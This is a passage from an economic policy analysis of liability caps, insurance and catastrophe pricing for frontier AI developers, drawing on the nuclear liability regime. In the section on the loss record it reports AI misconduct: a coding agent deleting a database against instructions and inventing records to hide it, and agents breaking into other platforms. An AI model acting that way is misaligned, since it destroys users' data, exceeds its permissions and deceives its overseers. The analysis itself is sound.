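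The second Hawley bill would also apply to businesses that operate AI agents, and it includes criminal liability (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley spoke of "reckless" design when he announced the bill (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026), but later coverage described a duty to set reasonable limits. The difference matters because recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, which is harder to prove than carelessness.

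Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would go further. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The act would impose a form of strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act's liability rules "ambitious." The Act's outline also includes civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

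A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would classify the development and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. According to the institute's summary of the bill (2026), a company that released a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Companies could not use contracts to shift the liability to customers.

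Accepting liability in principle has little effect without a workable standard. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem in its review of a frontier developer's policy blueprint, which accepted liability for severe harms "with no blanket safe harbor" but didn't explain how that liability would work.

### What victims would have to prove

The White House prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). It is less clear how liable they are under existing law.

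Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down its emergency room. To win a negligence case, the hospital would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take and show that it would have prevented the attack. But the developer has most of the evidence about how it trained and tested the model. It could also argue that no known precaution would have worked, which may well be true of a system that even its makers don't fully understand.

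The hospital might sue on other grounds. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) explains that sellers are strictly liable for injuries from defective products, and that companies can be strictly liable for unusual activities that remain very dangerous even with reasonable care. Courts would have to decide whether an AI model is a product and whether training or releasing one is such an activity. Negligence law in most states also gives limited help to businesses that lose money without injury or property damage, as customers of a hacked bank might.

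Several parties may also share the blame. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the model's maker, the cloud provider, the business that customized the agent and the user who gave it the task. Dividing the blame is even harder when a business builds an agent on a model that anyone can download.

Criminal law has a further gap because the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, a requirement that is difficult to apply to an AI agent acting on its own. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that nobody would be legally responsible if an agent did something a person would be prosecuted for. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more optimistic about civil cases. He told senators that tort law had adapted to new situations for centuries, but he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

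On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a break-in by the company's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. The case will test whether courts consider such an attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Even a victim who wins in court can collect only what the developer has. Large developers can pay substantial claims. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit brought by authors. But much of a developer's value depends on investors' expectations of future profits, and a catastrophe could destroy that value just when victims need the money. A developer may therefore be unable to pay for the largest losses, as a bankrupt reactor operator would be.

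### How much insurance developers can buy

Insurance could pay victims when a developer can't, but insurers have been cautious. Ordinary business policies often cover some AI losses because they don't exclude them, but insurers have started adding exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

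The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's wording would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion, so the requests show that insurers are worried about AI liabilities but don't show how many policies already exclude them.

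Other insurers sell AI cover as a separate product. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched publicly in 2025, offered cover of up to $50 million for losses from AI agents. These policies mainly suit businesses that sell or use AI tools, and are far too small to cover the catastrophes that frontier developers might cause.

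The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although another of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than the $500 million of insurance at an American reactor site, and less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage at which the Illinois safe harbor would have begun to apply.

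One reason for the low limits is that many AI losses can happen at once. A pump failure at one reactor doesn't make pumps fail elsewhere, but thousands of businesses may use the same AI model and suffer from the same error on the same day. An insurer relies on premiums from customers without losses to pay the claims of the others, which doesn't work if they all have losses together. Selling more policies on the same model would then increase the insurer's risk instead of spreading it.

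### A nuclear-style scheme for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes adapting the nuclear liability system to AI. A special liability rule would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove fault, but they could claim only from the developer, and only up to a limit. Developers would have to carry insurance for this liability.

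Compulsory insurance is central to the argument. A developer that can't pay for a catastrophe has too little financial reason to prevent one, but an insurer that would have to pay has a reason to demand precautions. Trout also expects insurance to correct a "winner's curse." When companies disagree about how dangerous a new model is, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to release it first. An insurer could charge that company more or refuse to cover it.

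Trout expects insurers to model how AI disasters might happen, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation, partly because nuclear insurers have done similar work. Nuclear insurance is a weaker precedent for pricing AI risk, because nuclear insurers set their rates by judgment and have little reason to study losses above the sum they cover.

In a second paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government cover losses too large for private insurers and charge developers a yearly fee based on the risk. Under Price-Anderson, by contrast, reactor owners pay nothing for protection above the cap. If the developers' fee equaled the expected loss, the implicit subsidy would disappear.

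To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers' own, and pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Experts earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, which rewards them for honestly reporting an opinion they suspect is unpopular. But if nobody knows the probability of a disaster, as Heyes suspected was true of the largest nuclear accidents, the survey will only produce honest guesses.

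Trout would spend the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, in which a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project would receive $16 million if four developers each gave $1 million, but only $4 million if one developer gave the full $4 million. The public money therefore goes mainly to research that several developers consider useful.

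### The case for punitive damages

Weil (2024) argued in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that the creators of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm they cause, instead of having their liability limited. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains how this could work even for disasters that no company could pay for.

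His solution is to make developers pay in advance, through punitive damages after smaller accidents that revealed the same danger. Suppose a disaster would cost H and has a yearly probability of p, while a smaller accident from the same cause has a probability of q. The extra damages for each smaller accident would be

D = p × H / q

If a $5 trillion disaster is one-thousandth as likely as the smaller accident, D is $5 billion. A developer that paid $5 billion after each smaller accident would bear the full expected cost of the disaster without ever having to pay $5 trillion.

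The idea doesn't work if the disaster comes first, because no smaller accident will have triggered the payment. A court would also have to estimate p, the same problem that makes the nuclear subsidy so uncertain. And American law limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, Weil's $5 billion would be 50 times the compensation. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil would not require.

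### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Trout's and Weil's proposals both assume that developers would be more careful if they might have to pay damages. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability and insurance can do much to make developers more careful. They draw on the history of cyber insurance, which many people hoped would improve computer security. Insurers struggled to learn which precautions prevented attacks, because good data were scarce and the threats kept changing. They also found it hard to impose strict conditions, since customers could switch to a less demanding competitor.

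For insurers, AI resembles both cybersecurity and nuclear power. As in cybersecurity, the technology changes quickly and faces deliberate attackers. But the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier labs. A single insurance pool could inspect them all closely without losing them to competing insurers, much as the nuclear pool covers every American reactor site. Such a pool might prevent some accidents by finding poor security or careless testing, but it would have even less claims experience than nuclear insurers have for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

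## Applying the valuation methods to AI developers

The formula for the nuclear subsidy works for any liability cap, including one Congress might someday give frontier AI developers, but there is far less evidence about the inputs for AI. Suppose a developer's models could cause a $500 billion disaster. A cap of $15 billion, about the size of the American nuclear cap, would be worth $4.85 billion a year to that developer if the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 percent, and $48.5 million if it is 0.01 percent. None of the nuclear methods can yet establish which probability is more accurate.

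### A hypothetical cap of $15 billion

The nearest equivalent of a reactor-year is a developer-year, meaning one frontier developer operating for one year. This unit suits a liability cap because a court would order the company to pay, whichever of its models caused the damage. It is less uniform than a reactor-year, because large reactors are similar in size, while one AI developer may have many times more users than another.

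For AI developers, revenue can replace the price of electricity as the basis for comparison. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. The table shows each result as a share of that revenue. All the other inputs are hypothetical. The loss is $500 billion and the cap is $15 billion, which leaves an excess of $485 billion.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Developer would otherwise pay in full | Developer has $300 billion to lose | Full payment plus Swiss risk charge |
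|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.85 billion (9.7%) | $2.85 billion (5.7%) | $17.0 billion (34%) |
| 0.1% | $485 million (1.0%) | $285 million (0.6%) | $4.3 billion (8.6%) |
| 0.01% | $48.5 million (0.1%) | $28.5 million (0.06%) | $1.3 billion (2.5%) |

The third column uses bankruptcy as the baseline, so the cap saves the developer only the $285 billion between the cap and the most it could lose. The last column adds 25 percent of the standard deviation. In the first row, this charge is 0.25 × √0.01 × $485 billion, or about $12.1 billion. The cap saves the developer this charge only if it would otherwise have bought full cover.

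At a 1 percent chance, the AI cap would be a larger subsidy relative to the size of the business than the nuclear cap. The nuclear subsidy estimated from the accident record is $18.4 million per reactor-year, about 3 percent of the $600 million a year that the Congressional Budget Office's figures imply for a new plant. At a 0.01 percent chance, the AI cap would be worth 0.1 percent of revenue.

How much a developer has to lose is also uncertain. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). At a 1 percent chance of disaster, the cap would save Anthropic $1.16 billion a year if it could pay only its cash. If it could raise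 half its market value, the saving would be $4.7 billion, nearly the same as with full payment. The lower figure seems more realistic after a catastrophe. Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so its suppliers could compete with victims for what remained.

A subsidy that stays the same in dollars can shrink quickly as a share of a developer's revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which would reduce a fixed subsidy's share by nearly a third.

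### What premiums could show

To infer the odds of an AI disaster from insurance, an economist needs a premium that pays only for AI risk, and such premiums are rare. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from general policies that don't mention AI, whose premiums pay mostly for ordinary business risks. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that this unintended cover is also shrinking. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build a proper market for AI insurance.

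Policies written specifically for AI have low limits. OpenAI reportedly bought $300 million of cover. Suppose it pays $9 million a year, an invented figure, and that expected claims make up 70 percent of the premium. The insurer would then expect to pay out $6.3 million a year, so the annual chance of a loss above $300 million could be at most 2.1 percent.

A loss of $500 billion is about 1,700 times larger than that policy. How much rarer it is depends on the curve's exponent, and the premium fits each of the following three exponents equally well. With the exponent of 0.55 that Wheatley and colleagues found for nuclear accidents, a loss of at least $500 billion would happen once in 2,800 developer-years. It would happen once in 79,000 developer-years with an exponent of 1, and once in 130 million with an exponent of 2.

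Larger policies would help, but probably not enough. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could offer a single business billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they work together. This may be optimistic, since Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance. Even they expect private insurers to cover catastrophes only up to the low tens of billions of dollars. A $15 billion cap would fall within or just below that range, so even a mature insurance market would provide few prices for losses above the cap.

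Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also said that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). If insurers lack the expertise, their premiums would be weak evidence of the subsidy's size even if the policies were large enough.

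### What could replace a reactor safety study

A safety study for an AI model would trace the steps that could lead from the model to a disaster, as a reactor study does for a core melt. In an example with invented numbers, ten criminal groups a year try to use a model to attack a power grid, and one in a hundred gets past the model's safeguards. One in ten of those groups gains an ability from the model that it would otherwise lack, and the grid's defenses then fail one time in ten. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.1 percent chance of a successful attack each year. If the attack costs $500 billion, the cap in the earlier example is worth $485 million a year.

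Developers can measure some of these steps. A standard test can measure the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards, much as a maintenance record shows how often a pump fails to start. Trout and colleagues propose setting insurance prices using such test scores and data on how customers use the system, its safeguards and the industry it works in. The insurer would then add a charge for losses that could hit many customers at once.

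But attackers, unlike pumps, can respond to failure by trying a different approach. If each group in the example can try 100 approaches, each with an independent 1 percent chance of working, 63 percent of the groups will get past the safeguards instead of 1 percent. A test that measures only single attempts would miss this increase, which raises the expected number of successful attacks from 0.001 to 0.063 a year and the cap's value from $485 million to about $31 billion.

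Failures with a shared cause are also a greater problem for AI developers than for reactors. A developer may use one copy of a model to monitor another, but both copies can have the same blind spot. Multiplying their failure rates would then make the system look much safer than it is, as it would for two emergency generators that the same flood could disable.

The steps outside the model are even harder to measure, because they depend on how many people want to cause a disaster and how well other companies and governments defend themselves. A developer's risk disclosures don't necessarily fill this gap. Anthropic told investors in its filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It described hostile use, weapons, models that replicate and models that operate on their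 own. An analyst can use such a list to choose which sequences to study, but the calculation also needs a probability and a cost for each one.

Expert forecasts provide probabilities. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, and a tenth of respondents gave 25 percent or more, according to Lawfare. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher put the odds of extinction above 10 percent.

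Turning such a forecast into a rate per developer-year requires a time span and a number of developers. A 5 percent chance spread evenly across five developers is about 0.04 percent per developer-year over 25 years, or 0.01 percent over 100 years. Both rates fall within the table's range, but they are for a different event. A disaster could cost $500 billion without threatening human survival, and such disasters are probably more likely than extinction. A useful survey would ask experts about the yearly chance of specific amounts of damage for which a court might hold a developer liable.

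The Institute for Law & AI calls estimating these risks a "formidable epistemic challenge" but points out that any program to reduce AI risk depends on an estimate, at least implicitly. This is a fair reason to make a rough estimate, but the estimate would still be too imprecise to put a price on a cap.

### What the loss record can show

About five frontier developers have operated for roughly four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That makes some 20 developer-years, compared with more than 20,000 reactor-years. No AI accident has cost close to $500 billion, but this is very weak evidence about how likely one is. The chance of having no such disaster so far would be 82 percent if the yearly chance per developer were 1 percent, and 99.8 percent if it were 0.01 percent.

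With no disasters in 20 developer-years, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the chance of a disaster is about 15 percent per developer per year. The cap could then be worth as much as $73 billion a year, more than OpenAI's revenue. If the risk stayed the same, ruling out a rate of even 1 percent would take about 300 developer-years without a disaster, or another 56 years with five companies.

Few AI incidents have a known cost that could help fit a curve. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is an exception, but it ended a copyright dispute, and the frequency of copyright disputes cannot be used to estimate the frequency of cyberattacks or deaths. In November 2025 seven families sued AI developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). Those cases and California's lawsuit over the Hugging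 Face break-in may eventually produce figures for damages.

Trout and colleagues describe accidents that are closer to what a cap would cover. A coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's database after being told to make no changes, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the loss. Another agent broke into an AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey and within two hours could read and rewrite its database. In an earlier case, Air Canada had to honor a discount that its chatbot had made up. The airline paid, not an AI developer, so the cost would not belong in an estimate of developers' liability.

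A usable record would need to include each accident's cost to other people, the share for which the developer was liable, and how much people were using the models at the time. Trout and colleagues compare an index of incidents with an index of usage, which can show whether incidents are growing faster than use. They also want insurers to share claims data and governments to require companies to report severe incidents. Those steps would improve estimates of ordinary losses within a few years, but would provide little direct evidence about a $500 billion loss until one had happened.

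### Published attempts to price an AI catastrophe

The published calculation closest to a subsidy estimate values the protection provided by bankruptcy rather than by a legal cap. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, imagines an AI company worth $800 billion with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. He assumes that any claim above $400 billion would bankrupt it. Eliminating the risk is then worth $500 million to society but only $40 million to the company, so the company can ignore $460 million of expected damage.

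Adding a $15 billion cap to Baker's example would save the company at most $38.5 million, because bankruptcy already protects it from most of the loss. The effect on safety could be much larger than that saving. His figures imply that every $20 million of safety spending makes the disaster ten times less likely. Without a cap, the company would spend $13.3 million, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. With the cap, its expected liability before any safety spending is only $1.5 million, so liability would give it no reason to spend anything. The public's expected loss would rise from $109 million to $500 million. (Baker gives the lower figure as $122 million, apparently because he included the $13.3 million of safety spending.)

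Baker chose these numbers as an illustration, and real developers have other reasons to prevent a disaster, such as keeping their customers. The example still shows that a cap's value to a company can be a poor measure of the harm the cap causes, as in Horst's model of reactor operators.

AI Frontiers published a price for insuring part of the risk through catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a fund and receive a yearly payment from AI developers. If a disaster met the agreed conditions, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 percent of the fund each year and a charge for bearing risk of four to six times that amount. The yearly payment is therefore

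2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the fund

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even a $5 billion fund would cover only a third of the hypothetical $15 billion cap.

The 2 percent is an assumption not based on loss data, and the $10 million is a guess at what developers might be willing to pay. The risk charge is better supported, because investors in natural disaster bonds have typically received two to five times the expected loss, and more when the risk was new or hard to model. The Swiss formula would give a premium of 5.5 percent for a 2 percent chance of losing the whole fund, so investors in AI bonds would charge roughly twice as much.

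Applying 10 to 14 percent to the $485 billion above the cap would give a premium of $49 billion to $68 billion a year, which is at least roughly equal to OpenAI's revenue. The calculation would repeat Denenberg's mistake, because a 2 percent chance of emptying a $500 million fund doesn't imply a 2 percent chance of a $500 billion disaster.

A real market in these bonds would still provide evidence that no other method does. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought them at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they didn't trust the payout conditions, or because an AI disaster would probably hit their technology shares too. Hurricane bonds have no such link to the stock market, so AI bonds may need to pay more than hurricane bonds for the same chance of loss.

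The charge for bearing risk could be much smaller for taxpayers. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI. Suppose that a $500 billion disaster also cost the economy $3 trillion, and that 130 million households with resources of $500,000 each shared all the losses equally. With the same risk aversion as in the nuclear example, compensating victims would cost taxpayers about 11 percent more than the expected loss, whereas the Swiss charge is 250 percent of the expected loss at a 1 percent chance of disaster.

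### How AI models differ from reactors as insured risks

A reactor stays much the same for decades, but a developer may release several new models in a year. Trout and colleagues say the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, and they expect statistics from past claims to lag behind. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every year. After four years, it is 1.6 percent, while the five-year average is only 0.62 percent. The value of the cap has grown from $485 million to $7.8 billion. Better safeguards could make newer models less dangerous, but Trout and colleagues find that reliability is improving more slowly than capability. An estimate based on older models is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. If models change faster than losses accumulate, past losses can't be used to estimate the current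 rate.

The small number of AI developers would have little effect on the subsidy estimate for a $500 billion loss. A nuclear-style retrospective premium would divide $15 billion among five companies instead of 95 reactors, so each would owe $3 billion, or $3.75 billion if the one responsible had gone bankrupt. The others might struggle to pay if governments shut down similar models after the disaster. But if only half the $15 billion arrived, the uncompensated part of the loss would grow from $485 billion to $492.5 billion, which raises the estimate by 1.5 percent. In a $15 billion accident, the same shortfall would leave half the victims' losses uncompensated.

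Sharing liability among developers could also make a cap more valuable. A proposal published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would hold frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay. If five companies had $300 billion each, they could together cover the $500 billion disaster. Capping their total liability at $15 billion would save the industry $4.85 billion for each developer-year with a 1 percent chance of disaster, compared with $2.85 billion if each company were liable only for its own disasters.

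Losses that hit many customers at once, which already help keep AI insurance limits low, have a much larger effect. Trout and colleagues note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments. AI losses may therefore lack independence, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists as one of the usual conditions for insurability.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 business customers, and each has a 0.1 percent chance a year of losing $5 million because of the model. The expected loss is $500 million a year, whether the failures are independent or simultaneous. If they are independent, about 100 customers suffer losses in a typical year. The total stays far below the $15 billion cap, so the cap is worth practically nothing. If all the customers suffer losses together once in a thousand years, the loss is $500 billion and the cap is worth $485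 million a year, because nearly all of the loss is above the cap.

Linked losses also raise the risk charge. If five developers each had a 1 percent chance of disaster, and those disasters were independent, a single insurer covering all five could cut its charge for each from $12.1 billion to $5.4 billion. An attack method that worked on every developer's models would remove most of that saving.

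Deliberate misuse raises the estimate by adding disasters that would not happen by accident. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to Trout and colleagues. The company has also warned investors that its most capable models could help people who want dangerous weapons. But misuse can also lower the estimate, because courts may blame the criminal instead of the developer. If they held the developer liable in only a quarter of misuse disasters, a cap worth $4.85 billion under full liability would be worth $1.2 billion, though the public would bear the same damage. Methods that rely on stable failure rates also fail for misuse, because it depends on criminals' choices. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to keep struggling to price it, as they have with cybercrime.

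The method cannot account for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay. The worst possible outcome therefore adds nothing to the implicit subsidy, however likely it is.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes a way to charge for extinction risk in advance, through punitive damages of the kind Weil proposes. If deploying a system created a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the dollar cost of extinction, spread across the damages for smaller accidents. At the $5 million per death that the Congressional Budget Office used, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $40 quadrillion, so the developer would owe $40 billion. This is 80 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue, for a probability 50,000 times lower than the median in the 2023 survey. At the survey's 5 percent, the charge would be $2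 quadrillion. No company could pay that, so the practical choice would be whether to allow the system at all.

### Whether benefits to other people justify the subsidy

A defender of an AI cap could accept all of this and reply that AI also brings large benefits to people who neither make it nor pay for it. Developers who can't charge for those benefits may build too little, so this is a second-best argument, like the nuclear one about pollution from coal and gas. Faster drug research is a plausible example, since a discovery can help patients who never use an AI model.

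Trout and colleagues cite the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI could raise American output by up to 5.4 percent over ten years. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company calculates that about $200 billion of this gain depends on insurers helping businesses to adopt AI with confidence. It reached this figure by scaling the IMF's result to a lower score for the country's AI preparedness. The calculation doesn't estimate what a liability cap would add. It also counts gains that developers and their customers would keep, which already give them a reason to invest.

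To justify a cap, its defenders would need to measure how much useful AI it would add and how much of the benefit would go to people outside the industry and its customers. If the cap secured a quarter of the $200 billion, and a fifth of that went to these outsiders, they would gain $10 billion a year. If five developers each had a 1 percent annual chance of causing the $500 billion disaster, the expected losses above the cap would be about $24 billion a year, and the cap would leave the public worse off. At 0.1 percent, the expected losses would be $2.4 billion a year, and the cap could be worthwhile.

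That comparison still omits any extra accidents that would happen because developers took less care. As with reactors, the cap would also be worth most to the developers whose models could do the most damage. Anyone making a complete case for the cap would therefore have to compare it with direct payments for drug research or safety testing, as well as with no subsidy.
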